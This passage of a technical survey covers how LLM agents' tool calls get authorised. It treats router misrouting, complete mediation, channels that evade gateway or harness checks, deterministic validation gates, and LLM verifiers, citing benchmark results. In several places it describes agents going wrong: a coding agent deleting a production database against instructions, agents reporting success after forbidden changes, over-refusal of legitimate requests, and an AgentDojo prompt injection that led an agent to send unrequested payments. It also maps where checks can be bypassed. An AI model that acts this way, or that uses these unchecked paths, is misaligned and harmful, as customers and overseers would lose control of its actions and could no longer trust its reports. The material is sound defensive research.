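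*Countermind* (Schwarz, 2025) proposes sending each class of request to a different handler. Code for analysis goes to an isolated sandbox. The router either blocks a request to change the system's configuration or sends it to an administrator's interface that requires a second proof of identity. Ordinary conversation goes towards the main model. If the classifier mistook a configuration change for conversation, the system would not require that second proof.

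Later layers might still stop the change. Countermind gives each request rights to specific areas of the model's knowledge and tools. Some of these rights depend on the user's apparent intent, so the classifier's error could carry over into them. Others are more robust, such as a rule that denies certain uses of tools unless the user is a privileged developer. The design is conceptual, and Schwarz reports no tests of it. Its sandbox guarantee also assumes that every request path ends in the sandbox and that no privileged side channel exists, so the guarantee doesn't cover a bypass.

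### Complete mediation and unprotected paths

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) addresses such gaps with complete mediation, one of its eight design principles. It requires the system to check authority on every access, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. In an agent, the principle would cover retries, fallbacks and any code that runs when the classifier breaks.

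The principle also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. Springdrift lacked one while subordinate agents could pass as the operator. Stored decisions are suspect too, because if the bank's gate approves a customer once and reuses the result for the rest of the conversation, a call can go through after the customer has lost the permission.

Saltzer and Schroeder also explained that unwanted paths survive testing because people normally don't try improper routes, so nobody notices that they work. They recommended mechanisms small enough for people to inspect line by line. They also preferred rules that state what to permit over rules that state what to refuse. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to lock someone out, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed. A router that blocks dangerous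 requests and passes everything else, including its own errors, has the same weakness as a list of prohibitions. Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses lists the same gap as *CWE-424*, "Improper Protection of Alternate Path", which covers products that do not sufficiently protect every path to a restricted function or resource. Its example is a document-sharing tool that hid certain directories from listings but still delivered their files on direct request. MITRE classes the weakness as a form of failing to use complete mediation and traces it to the architecture and design stage.

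Misrouting is therefore a new way to reach an old weakness, the unprotected path. In ordinary software someone usually has to look for such a path, but in a routed agent a customer can reach it by accident, just by phrasing a command as a question.

### Which actions a check can cover

Complete mediation requires knowing every path to an effect, and an agent has more of them than its list of tools shows. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 channels through which a model's decision can take effect. It compares seven ways of placing a check, plus an eighth design with no check.

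Three of the designs use a gateway, a checkpoint between the harness and the servers that provide its tools. The basic version covers tool servers reached over HTTP, the web's standard protocol. Another version also blocks direct network connections, and a third puts local tool servers behind the gateway as well. Three others place checks inside the harness: its own permission system, that system combined with a gateway, and a policy engine that examines each call's arguments. The last design puts the check in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every program's access to files and networks.

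The table gives the researchers' analysis of each design. "Depends" means that the result varies with how engineers have connected the parts.

| How the effect occurs | Basic gateway | Gateway, direct network access blocked | Gateway for all tool servers, direct network access blocked | Inside the harness (three designs) | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool changes only the harness's memory | Missed | Missed | Missed | Checked | Missed |
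| The harness process accesses a file or network socket directly | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Checked |
| The harness starts another program | Missed | Missed | Missed | Checked | Checked |
| The agent's code opens a network connection directly | Missed | Blocked | Blocked | Missed | Checked |
| A local helper service acts or relays a request | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Checked |
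| The harness calls a tool server over HTTP | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| It calls a local tool server through standard input and output | Missed | Missed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| It calls a local tool server another way | Missed | Missed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| A tool itself calls a tool server | Depends | Depends | Depends | Missed | Checked |
| The agent delegates to another agent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | Checked |
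| The agent gives a job to a scheduler | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Depends |
| A program keeps running after the call ends | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Checked |
| The harness acts on the model's text without a tool call | Missed | Depends | Depends | Missed | Checked |
| The harness makes another kind of request to a tool server | Depends | Depends | Depends | Missed | Checked |
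| A tool server sends a request back to the harness | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Checked |

The basic gateway reliably checks one channel, the harness designs check five, and a kernel check could cover 13. Five channels escape every design short of a kernel check, so combining gateways with harness checks still misses them.

A kernel check has wide coverage but works with less detail than a gateway. A gateway can read the function name and the card identifier, while a kernel check has only low-level facts such as file names and network addresses. It could detect a connection to the bank's card server, but not whether the request was to view or cancel a card, or whose card it was, so it could not enforce the ownership rule the bank needs.

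Delegation matters most for misrouting because a router that hands a request to a specialised agent may be delegating. According to Toyoda and colleagues, the second agent's actions are checked if it shares the first agent's code for running tool calls or inherits its enforcement settings. If the bank built its card agent and general-questions agent separately, they may not have that code or those settings in common.

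### What the guardscope runs found

The researchers tested the designs with 15 actions. Seven were tool calls, and the other eight wrote files, started programs, used the network or accessed credentials without going through a tool server. A script replayed the same actions in each run without an LLM, so a model's choices could not cause differences between runs. A separate sensor recorded kernel activity, and the researchers compared its record with each control's log.

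The basic gateway, part of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, recorded decisions only for tool calls over HTTP. Checks inside the harness covered all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions. Adding a gateway to the harness's permission system gave the checks more information but didn't extend them to any other actions.

ActPlane, the kernel control, had nearly the opposite result. It missed all seven tool calls but checked seven of the eight other actions, stopping one of them. It missed the eighth, a network message, because of a documented gap. A kernel control covers only the operations its developers have attached a check to, so the kernel column in the table is an upper limit. On these results, ActPlane and a harness check together would have missed one of the 15 actions, although the researchers did not run that combination.

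The actions used only four of the 15 channels, so the findings on delegation and several other channels rest on analysis alone. An action counts as "checked" if it passed through a checkpoint, even if a badly written policy allowed it.

None of the eight designs puts the check inside the system that carries out the action, where OWASP advises developers to put authorisation. At the bank, the card system carries out every cancellation, whichever channel the request came through, so an ownership check there would cover them all. However, the card system would need the identity of the customer making each request. If the agent uses one shared login for everybody, the check cannot distinguish a card's owner from a stranger.

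### Effects without a tool call

An answer path without tools may still be unsafe because some harnesses read the model's text and act on it directly, which is one of guardscope's channels. Toyoda and colleagues give the example of Aider, a coding assistant that parses the model's response. The effect can be a changed file, a new program or a network connection, with no tool call for a gate to inspect.

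A bank could create the same problem by connecting its assistant to older software. Suppose a ticketing system scans every reply for a line such as "ACTION: cancel 4471" and executes the command. The answer path could then cancel a card through its text, even though it has no tools or credentials. A reply can also leak data if the customer's app automatically loads a link or image in it, but preventing that is the output filter's job.

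Checks inside the harness run only when it dispatches a tool call, so they miss these effects. Blocking direct network access helps only if the effect is a network connection. The answer path is therefore safe only if it has no tools or credentials and no other software treats its text as an instruction. If the ticketing system must act on replies, it should send each proposed action through the shared gate first.

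### Gaps in agent toolkits

Agent toolkits can leave similar gaps by design. OpenAI's guardrails, for example, cover only certain agents in a chain and certain functions. A developer who adds a tool to a middle agent and forgets the tool's guardrail creates an unprotected path.

Toyoda and colleagues classified dozens of other systems, mostly from their documentation and source code. Gateways formed the largest group, and most of the systems used designs with narrow coverage. Microsoft's Agent 365, for example, enforces policy on the tool servers that an organisation has registered with it, so an unregistered server would presumably fall outside the check. The coding agents Claude Code and Gemini CLI have permission systems inside the harness, as does OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. Engineers can add a gateway to some of these, but coverage still depends on the configuration.

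In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 446 weaknesses disclosed in OpenClaw security advisories over about three and a half months in early 2026. The largest class was authorisation bypass, with 77, and another 18 involved missing authorisation. These figures don't show how many involved an alternate path, and the researchers did not study routers. They also warn of permission gates that run after the side effect, when a refusal is too late to prevent it.

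Automatic code analysis can help to find such gaps, but it needs rules written for agents. CodeQL, a standard tool, flagged 9.1% of the authorisation bypasses without such rules and 80.5% with rules that Zhang and colleagues wrote. Both figures are generous, because a bypass counted as flagged if the tool pointed to any file that the eventual fix changed. When the researchers ran their rules on OpenClaw's current code and inspected 25 of the results, only 3 matched a real weakness pattern, including an authorisation function that allowed access by default.

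A bank can also test for a bypass directly. Before each run, Toyoda and colleagues sent the control an action that its policy had to refuse, and continued only after the control had refused it and logged the refusal. The bank's engineers could do the same with a request to cancel a test card that belongs to someone else. They would force the classifier to return each of its labels in turn, and then an error, and have the model propose the cancellation each time. If the card is ever cancelled, they have found a bypass.

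## How a validation gate checks a tool call

A gate that covers every path is still useless if it makes the wrong decisions. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define a gate as a function:

*g*(tool name, arguments, state) → {allow, reject}

The tool name and arguments come from the model's proposed call. The state is the data the operator's systems hold at that moment, such as a booking record. The gate is ordinary code that reads the state but changes nothing. It doesn't call a language model, and it always gives the same result for the same inputs. If several gates apply to a call, the program runs them in order and stops at the first rejection.

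### A forbidden cancellation

Reddy and colleagues tested gates on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a company's written policy. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reproduces the main clauses of the benchmark's airline policy. Under that policy, a customer who has not yet flown any part of the trip can cancel on any of four grounds.

Suppose a customer writes, "Please cancel my flight, I only booked it this morning." The agent believes this and proposes a call to "cancel_reservation" with the booking number. The gate then looks up the booking:

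| Ground for cancelling | Booking record (invented) | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer booked within the last 24 hours | Booked three days ago | No |
| The airline cancelled the flight | Flight on schedule | No |
| The ticket is business class | Economy | No |
| The customer has insurance that covers the reason | No insurance | No |

No ground for cancellation applies, so the gate rejects the call. The cancellation function never runs, and the model receives the reason for the rejection instead of a result. It can then explain the refusal or suggest something the policy allows. If the customer really had booked that morning, the gate would have allowed the same call with the same arguments.

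Without a gate, the cancellation would have gone through. The benchmark's airline tool checks that a reservation exists and then cancels it, even if the policy forbids the cancellation. Reddy and colleagues call such tools "policy-permissive". The violation is silent because the tool returns no error and the agent may report success.

In one benchmark task, the customer tries a similar trick, giving a false time to obtain a forbidden cancellation. Agents with gates handled it correctly in 16 of 16 runs, compared with at most 1 of 16 for agents without them.

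### Rules in the prompt

The agents without gates had the policy in their prompts. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this approach "Pretty Please" enforcement because it asks the model to comply but cannot stop it if it doesn't. One of Baracaldo's examples is a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing.

Prompt rules have a large effect. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on 535 episodes designed to provoke a violation. Without the policy in the prompt, the agent did not know the rules and made at least one violating call in 98.5% of episodes. With the policy in the prompt, the figure fell to 14.8%. The agent also refused 8.8% of legitimate requests.

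Every violation in this test used a tool the agent was allowed to call, so a list of permitted tools would have caught none of them. The calls were violations because of their arguments, the record involved or the circumstances, for example a transfer above the limit.

A prompt rule makes the model less likely to propose a forbidden call, while a gate determines whether a proposed call runs. A bank can use both, and Baracaldo accepts prompt rules as guidance. Relying on them for a rule precise enough for code to enforce is a mistake. A prompt rule also helps little when the model knows the rule but has the facts wrong, as with the customer who lied about the booking time.

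### The Command Gate theorem

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, state the guarantee that a gate can give. In their design, the model can only propose an action from a fixed list *A*, with parameters of set types. A checker that contains no language model then computes:

σ(action, parameters, context) → {allow, deny}

The context includes the user's identity and the session's scope. If the result is "allow", a trusted program turns the proposal into a tool call. According to the Command Gate theorem, published in February 2026, if σ is correctly implemented, no model output can cause an action that is outside *A* or that σ denies.

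The theorem follows almost immediately from its assumptions, so it is most useful as a list of things for an engineer to verify:

- **The policy function is correct.** The theorem covers only actions that σ denies. If the bank's rules mistakenly let customers cancel other people's cards, the gate will allow it.
- **No model takes part in the decision.** Persuasive text can't sway a comparison between two account numbers, but it might sway a language model that acts as the checker.
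- **Every call passes through the gate.** This is complete mediation.

The facts in the context must also be true. If the gate relies on the model's output to establish that the customer has confirmed, the model can influence the decision even though it isn't part of the checker. Yu and colleagues prevent this by accepting facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages.

The intent classifier's label is not an input to σ. If a customer asks "Can you cancel the card ending 9020?" and the model proposes the cancellation, the gate makes the same decision whether the request went down the answer path or the action path. Misrouting can change which calls the model proposes, but not the gate's decision on a given call. A shared gate therefore prevents the bypass described earlier.

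If a designer added the label to the context, σ would still be deterministic, but customers could influence its decisions through their wording.

Bhattarai and Vu limit their claim to what they call authorization security, which means that forbidden actions do not run. The claim doesn't cover harm done through permitted actions. For example, a user who is allowed to send emails can still send a harmful one.

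### Who sets the limits in KAIJU

A gate also needs protection from whoever supplies its inputs. *KAIJU* bases the decision on four variables and lets no party, including the model, control more than one.

| Variable | What it determines | Who sets it | Possible use in a bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which tools the agent may use | The operator's policy | Card tools but no loan tools |
| Intent | The strongest effect allowed in this task | The caller | Viewing only |
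| Impact | How strong an effect this call has | The tool's author | Viewing is 0, changing is 1, deleting is 2 |
| Clearance | Whether this user may act on this resource | An external service | The card belongs to the customer |

A call runs only if it meets three conditions:

tool ∈ scope

impact(tool, arguments) ≤ min(intent, the scope's cap for that tool)

clearance(tool, arguments, user) = allow

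"Intent" here is a number set by whoever or whatever starts the task, not the classifier's label. A scheduled job runs at 0 and can only observe, a human operator runs at 1, and an explicit override raises the level to 2. If someone at level 1 asks the agent to delete a file, the gate blocks the call because deletion has an impact of 2. The model can't raise the level, because that would let it approve its own actions.

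A session ceiling can protect against misrouting when the bank knows in advance what the session is for. An assistant on the help pages could always run at level 0, so no question there could lead to a cancelled card. A general-purpose chat is harder to protect. It must be able to cancel cards for customers who ask, so "How do I cancel my card?" and "Cancel my card" are subject to the same ceiling. If the bank raised the ceiling only when the classifier detected a command, a model would again be setting the limit.

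KAIJU also hides the reason for a rejection. The model is told only that a step failed, so it can't learn where the limits are by trying variations. Reddy and colleagues' system returns the reason, which helps the agent find a permitted alternative but also reveals the rule. KAIJU's main experiments measure speed and task completion, so the argument for its gate is based mostly on the design.

### The airline experiment

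In a study published in July 2026, Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates by hand from the airline policy. They ran all 50 of the benchmark's airline tasks five times with the gates and five times without, for 250 trials per condition. The agent was gpt-4o-mini, and gpt-4.1 simulated the customer. In 78% of failures, the final database was wrong but no tool had returned an error.

| Agent | Trials per condition | Success without gates | Success with gates |
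|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| gpt-4o-mini, repeated with new random seeds | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| gpt-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

Safety checks here increased the number of tasks the agent completed, though they often reduce it, because they blocked forbidden changes that would have left the database in the wrong state and failed the task. The agent also became more consistent. The share of tasks that gpt-4o-mini completed in all five trials rose from 8% to 26%.

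gpt-4o-mini's success rate rose most on the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected at least one call, from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The evidence for gpt-5.2 is weaker because it comes from a single run, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain is wide, from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. Gates rejected calls in 43 of its 250 trials, though some rejections may have been mistakes. Newer models may propose fewer forbidden changes, but Claude Sonnet 5's results with the policy in its prompt suggest that the problem remains.

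### Good gates and bad ones

The researchers also checked individual rejections after adding a fifth gate. They counted a rejection as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the blocked change. The last column shows how the success rate changed when they removed that gate and kept the other four.

| Gate | Rejections | Correct | Share correct | Change in success when removed (points) |
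|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation must be eligible | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 |
| Agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage changes must follow the allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 |
| Basic economy restrictions | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 |
| Number of passengers must not change | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 |

The cancellation gate was right every time, and it was the only one whose removal lowered the success rate. The baggage gate was wrong in 40 of 42 cases. Both gates were deterministic, so the baggage gate made its mistakes consistently. Because a good average across all the gates can hide a bad one, an operator has to test each gate separately.

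An agent can still fail a task after the gate correctly rejects its call. In one case the agent kept triggering the same rejection instead of looking for a permitted alternative, and it failed all five trials. This may help explain why removing the passenger gate raised the success rate, even though all nine of that gate's rejections were correct. A difference of a few points could also be noise.

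Gates added little where the tools already enforced the rules. In the benchmark's retail tasks, for example, the cancellation tool itself checks that an order is still pending. Success on eight of these tasks was 62.5% without gates and 57.8% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. A bug that blocked corrected retries explains much of the drop. On BFCL, a general test of function calling, the gate rejected no calls in 200 entries. A bank whose card system already refuses improper cancellations would gain little from repeating the check in the agent.

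Reddy and colleagues did not test whether a more forceful prompt would have produced part of the gain. Some of the gain may also have come from the rejection messages, which told the agent what it had done wrong. The researchers wrote the gates for the same 50 tasks they used to test them.

### When the gate itself breaks

The airline gates fail open, meaning that if a gate's code crashes, the program records the error and lets the call through. This is meant to keep bugs in the gates from blocking legitimate calls. That is reasonable in a benchmark, but at a bank an attacker could deliberately crash a gate to get a call through.

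*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, a specification from a company that builds authorisation software. It denies a call if the agent's credentials are invalid or the relevant policy is missing. Operators can make it fail open during development, but the log records this. KAIJU also denies a call if its external clearance service doesn't respond.

If the gate fails closed, an outage of the clearance service would stop a customer with a stolen card from cancelling it through the assistant, so the bank would need another way to take urgent requests.

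### Turning a written policy into rules

Writing gates by hand takes an engineer's time. NOMOS, which Yu and colleagues published in October 2026, uses a language model in advance to extract rules from a written policy. Ordinary code then enforces the rules on every call, with no model involved.

Each rule contains a condition, the tools it applies to and the policy sentence it came from. A prohibition blocks a call while its condition is true, for example while a ticket is basic economy. A precondition blocks a call until its condition becomes true, for example until the customer has confirmed. If a fact is missing, a prohibition lets the call through, whereas a precondition stops it. Preconditions are therefore the preferred rule type in NOMOS for confirmation and authorisation.

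The model that extracts the rules makes serious mistakes. The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it, so the agent could not have served any customer. NOMOS catches such errors by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their arguments. In the airline domain, the model produced 79 candidate rules, and 29 had defects of this general kind. Repairs, rejections and the merging of duplicates left 10 rules. In a separate test with all the checks turned off, 8 of the 14 resulting rules could not work.

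Other errors appear only when a rule is applied. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model turned this into a rule that banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time they are legitimate. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying old conversations through the rule, which would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully. A bank could test a new gate on its own logs in the same way before switching it on.

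With an open model of 26 billion parameters as the agent, NOMOS reduced the share of changes that broke policy from 66.3% to 2.6% in airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail tasks. The airline agent also made far fewer changes, 116 instead of 353, because the gate refused so many. Its success rate on single trials still rose from 39.2% to 47.6%. This increase was not statistically significant, but the gains in completing a task on two, three or four trials in a row were. Success in retail did not change significantly.

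### Code or a second model

A second language model can also check proposed calls. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a verifier of this kind, which reads the conversation as well as the call. Yu and colleagues built their own version and compared it with the compiled rules on the airline tasks:

| | Compiled rules | LLM verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a single trial | 47.6% | 47.2% |
| Success on all five trials | 32.0% | 38.0% |
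| Extra model calls in 250 conversations | 0 | 347 |
| Average time per conversation | 21.3 seconds | 37.1 seconds |

The compiled rules took about 3 microseconds per decision. Neither difference in success is statistically significant, but the test was too small to show that the two methods are equally good. For success on all five trials, the confidence interval for the difference runs from 6 points in favour of the rules to 18 points in favour of the verifier. The verifier's quality also depends on the model behind it. With a locally run model, its success on all five trials fell to 16%, significantly below the rules' rate.

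Language models can also get simple facts wrong. When Yu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge a sample of calls, it disagreed with their rule-based checker on 77. The conversation record showed that the model was wrong in 30 of those cases. For instance, it decided that bookings made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour deadline. The checker was wrong in 3 cases. Most of the other disagreements were about how to interpret the policy, such as whether one "yes" from a customer covers several changes.

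Shang and colleagues found similar limits in models that act as guards. Claude Haiku 4.5 let at least one violating call through in 10.5% of the episodes designed to provoke one and blocked 5.2% of legitimate episodes. A smaller model the researchers trained as a guard let violations through in 8.2% and blocked 7.5%. Both did better than GPT-6-luna, at 16.6% and 15.1%, but none of the three can guarantee that a violating call will be blocked.

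A model can apply a rule that nobody has turned into code. Code can enforce a rule only if someone has encoded it and the necessary facts are available before the call runs. In a simulated flight-booking service described in *PROBE* (2026), code could check 16 of the 20 policies. The other four needed judgement about language, including whether the customer had explicitly confirmed a change and whether the agent had revealed internal pricing.

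A bank could use code to check ownership, limits and account status, and a model to check rules that depend on the conversation. The model should be able to add a refusal but not overrule one from the code. This combination still needs testing against determined users. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates customers who keep pressing for forbidden actions. In its tests, two defences reduced failures by only 8% to 9% on average, though the count includes cases in which the agent merely failed to complete a legitimate request.

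### What a gate cannot judge

Some rules depend on facts that aren't in any record. The airline's fourth ground for cancelling requires insurance that covers the customer's reason. The booking shows whether the customer has insurance, but only the customer knows the reason. The gate has to accept the customer's stated reason, refuse the cancellation, or pass the case to a person.

The records can also be misleading. Yu and colleagues wrote a banking policy that allows payments to anyone in the account's transaction history. They warn that an attacker might get into that history by sending the customer an unsolicited payment, and the policy would then allow payments to the attacker.

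A gate also enforces faulty rules. NOMOS turned the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that blocked every call to the flight-change tool for basic economy bookings, including calls that changed only the cabin. But another clause allows customers to upgrade the cabin if they keep the same flights, so the gate refused some legitimate upgrades. The researchers' hand-written reference rules contained the same error, so comparing the two sets could not reveal it. Missing rules are even harder to notice because they produce no refusals. Of the 40 violations that remained in the retail test, 21 involved two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules.

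Finally, even a gate that can check whether an action can be undone can't determine whether the user wanted it. Yu and colleagues tested their gate on the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in documents the agent reads. The gate blocked every attempted payment to the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 attacks, the agent responded to the hidden instructions by paying someone already in the transaction history, which the policy allowed. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 attacks. In one of them, the user had only asked a question, and the agent sent four payments of $10,000 each.

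The policy prohibited changes the user had not requested, but the gate could check this only crudely. It treated any payment to a known payee as requested, and most other changes as requested if the user's messages contained a verb such as "update" or "pay". If a bank added "cancel" to that list, the gate would treat the question "How do I cancel my card?" as a request to cancel.

*Sapien* (2026) tries to give the gate the missing information. Before the agent starts work, a language model reads the user's request and writes a policy for that task alone. Code then checks every call against this policy and denies those that clearly fall outside what the user wanted. This could stop an agent from acting outside its task, but the policy depends on how well the model understands the request. If the model takes "How do I cancel my card?" as a command, it will write a policy that permits the cancellation.

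The request may also contain too little information to produce a useful policy. Yu and colleagues tested Progent, another system that generates a policy from each request, on the AgentDojo banking tasks. Attacks succeeded in 5.6% of cases, compared with 46.5% when the agent had no defence. Most of the successful attacks came from two tasks, one of which was a request to pay a bill "like last month". The request didn't specify the recipient, so a policy based on it could not rule out the attacker's account.

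## Letting the model propose a route and code decide whether to dispatch it

A check can also run earlier, when a router hands a request to the service that will carry it out. In RouteBR, a system built by Cao and colleagues, a language model proposes where a financial customer's request should go, and ordinary code decides whether to send it there. Their study is the closest there is to a controlled test of separating routing from enforcement, because it compares this design with a single model call that makes both decisions from the same information.

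In RouteBR, a route consists of an action, an object and an outcome. The action is one of five services: advice, information lookup, account analysis, support, or a protected operation. The object is what the action concerns, usually an exchange-traded fund (ETF), a basket of investments that trades like a share. The outcome is either to dispatch the request or to stop it by asking for clarification, deferring it, handing it off or rejecting it. A false dispatch is a request that was dispatched when it should have been stopped, and a false block is the reverse.

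### From proposal to dispatch

Suppose a bank used this design for cards, and an employee typed "Cancel my card" about a company card that only the employer may cancel. The controller would work through these steps:

1. The model reads the request, the recent conversation, a catalogue of services and a list of registered objects. In one call, it proposes the protected operation and the card. It also ranks up to three services, with its choice first.
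2. Code checks that the service is in the catalogue, that the object is on the list, and that the service accepts that type of object. If the proposal fails, the model may correct its format once, but may not change its choice. A second failure stops the request.
3. Code compares the chosen service and the current state with a list of rules in priority order, and applies the first rule that matches. Here the rule on missing permission matches, so the controller rejects the request.
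4. If the employee did have permission, a final rule would allow the request. Code would then check the object, and ask for clarification if the model had not been able to identify it.
5. Only after all these checks would the controller dispatch the request.

For an action *a*, an object *o* and a state *z*, the decision is:

*b* = decision of the first rule that matches (*a*, *z*)

result = *b*, if *b* ≠ ALLOW

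result = CLARIFY, if *b* = ALLOW and *o* is unresolved

result = DISPATCH(*a*, *o*), if *b* = ALLOW and *o* is valid for *a*

The model influences the result only through *a* and *o*.

RouteBR fails closed when the model's output is unusable, and developers cannot change that. Its rules are more permissive, because the last one allows anything that no earlier rule stopped. They are therefore a list of prohibitions, which Saltzer and Schroeder warned against, and if a developer forgets one, the requests it should have stopped will go through. The prototype in Chernov's (2026) *Brain API*, a proposed control layer for agents, had a related problem because it allowed anything not forbidden. Policies written in the Cedar language forbid anything not explicitly allowed, so the prototype would have inverted them, which Chernov noticed only when encoding Cedar's example policies. A bank could avoid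 the problem by making refusal the default for protected operations.

### Why the model sees neither the rules nor the state

RouteBR's prompt leaves out the rules and the state record, which holds facts such as whether the customer has permission. With that information, the model might label a forbidden cancellation as a support question because support was available, and the label would no longer describe what the customer had asked for. The limit on repairs has the same purpose, since a model that could choose again after each failure might keep choosing until a choice passed.

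The separation also helps with maintenance because engineers can change a rule without editing the prompt. If two requests differ only in a permission value, the model should make the same proposal for both, so any difference between the proposals must come from the model.

Without access to state, the model may find some requests harder to interpret. If a customer's only card is already cancelled, "Cancel my card" might be a question about whether the cancellation went through, but RouteBR's model would not have the card's status.

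### No second choice

When a rule blocks the model's first choice, the controller returns that rule's outcome and never tries the second. The lower-ranked services stay in the log, where engineers can use them to find ambiguous requests.

Other routers do substitute another agent. In Cheng and colleagues' AgentGate, when the second stage fails to name a valid agent, a simple formula scores the candidates, mainly by the words they share with the request, and the router picks the highest. The request then goes to an agent the model did not select, although the router is replacing a choice that failed rather than one that a policy refused.

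Chernov's design is mainly meant to replace forbidden options with permitted ones. Brain API collects several ways of meeting a goal, removes those that policy forbids, and selects the highest-ranked remaining option. A checker that receives only one proposal can refuse it but cannot find a better one. In a test with ten policies for configuring software, each with one compliant and one non-compliant option, the prototype chose the compliant option in 20 of 20 trials.

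The right approach depends on what the user asked for. Someone who requests a report may not care which service writes it, so a substitute still fulfils the request. But if a customer asks to cancel a card and the system freezes it instead, because freezing ranked second and needed less permission, the customer gets an action nobody requested, even if the rules also cover the substitute and allow it. If some services have weaker checks than others, substitution can also let a request bypass the stricter ones. Under RouteBR's ban on substitution, a customer may get a refusal when an acceptable alternative existed, although the bank could offer the alternative and wait for an answer.

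### The test

Cao and colleagues wrote 600 scenarios based on recurring patterns in confidential requests at a real financial institution. They reconstructed the wording to protect customers, and three of the institution's engineers reviewed the scenarios and the correct answers. The 40 ETFs were real, but the rules and states were synthetic. The rules covered conditions such as an unverified identity, a missing permission or an unavailable service.

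The main test used 320 scenarios that were not used to develop the prompt or choose the model. Of these, 200 were a general mix and 40 tested different ways of referring to an object, such as by code or as "it". The other 80 formed 40 pairs. Both requests in a pair had the same wording, conversation and object, but one value in the state record, such as a permission, was different, so that one request should go through and the other should be stopped. A system got credit for a pair only if it routed both requests correctly, so one that always dispatched or always refused would score zero on the pairs.

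RouteBR had two competitors, each a single model call, and all three systems used DeepSeek V4 Pro. One competitor did not receive the rules. The other received everything, including the state and the full list of rules, and chose the whole route itself.

| | One call, no rules | One call with the rules | RouteBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete route correct (200 general cases) | 41.0% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
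| Pairs correct (of 40) | 4 | 40 | 37 |
| False dispatches (of 166) | 127 | 1 | 0 |
| False blocks (of 114) | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Without the rules, the model chose the right action in 94.0% of the general cases but the right complete route in only 41.0%. A bank that tested only the action label would have approved a router that dispatched 127 of the 166 requests it should have stopped. The model had no rules to follow, so these results don't show that models are bad at following rules. RouteBR's model chose the right action in 95% of the same cases, so nearly all of the improvement came from applying the rules.

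The more useful comparison is with the single call that had the rules. The two designs were about equally accurate, so the study gives no reason to prefer either on accuracy alone. RouteBR's lead of four cases in 200 on complete routes could be due to chance (p = 0.344). The single call won the paired test 40 to 37, which could also be chance, since all three disagreements would favor the same system a quarter of the time if the two were equally good. One false dispatch against none is no evidence of a difference.

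The researchers also switched off parts of RouteBR. Without the state rules, it dispatched all 40 paired requests that should have stopped. The rules exist to stop those requests, so this confirms that they cause the stops but doesn't show that code is the only way to apply them. Without the object check, RouteBR stopped all 22 requests about specific objects that should have gone through. It dispatched nothing in that test, so it also made no false dispatches.

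### Rules in the model call

A single call is simpler to build, and the model can read the rules and the conversation together, which matters when a rule depends on what somebody said. In *PolicyGuard*, about two-thirds of the requirements in an airline policy concern procedure, such as whether the agent offered insurance and the customer answered. Code that checked only the arguments of each call cut the share of tasks Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all four trials from 72% to 58%, because it blocked legitimate changes. A second model that read the whole conversation raised the share to 78%. When the researchers hid the dialogue from a GPT 5.4 verifier, it approved no changes in the 104 trials that required one.

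RouteBR's code avoids this difficulty because the benchmark's state record already specifies whether a request is unclear in scope or unsupported. In a live bank, something, probably another model, would have to read the message to set those values, and the code would act on that model's mistakes.

The rules in the study were also easy. Each tests whether a value in the state equals a given value, and the first matching rule applies. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026), a study from Aethis, a company that builds a rule engine, tested models on rules with exceptions to exceptions. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right on one set of these rules, then failed the other seven in all 70 repeat attempts. A prompt that told it to consider each exemption separately reduced wrongful refusals from seven to four but produced 20 wrongful approvals. A later model might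 cope better, and GPT-5.4 matched the rule engine's perfect score on a harder set of 20 insurance cases.

Longer lists of rules may also be harder for a model to follow. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports a test in which five models were given between 10 and 160 rules for writing a short essay, and the share of essays that met every rule fell as the number of rules grew. However, the essays had to meet all the rules at once, whereas a router needs only the first rule that matches.

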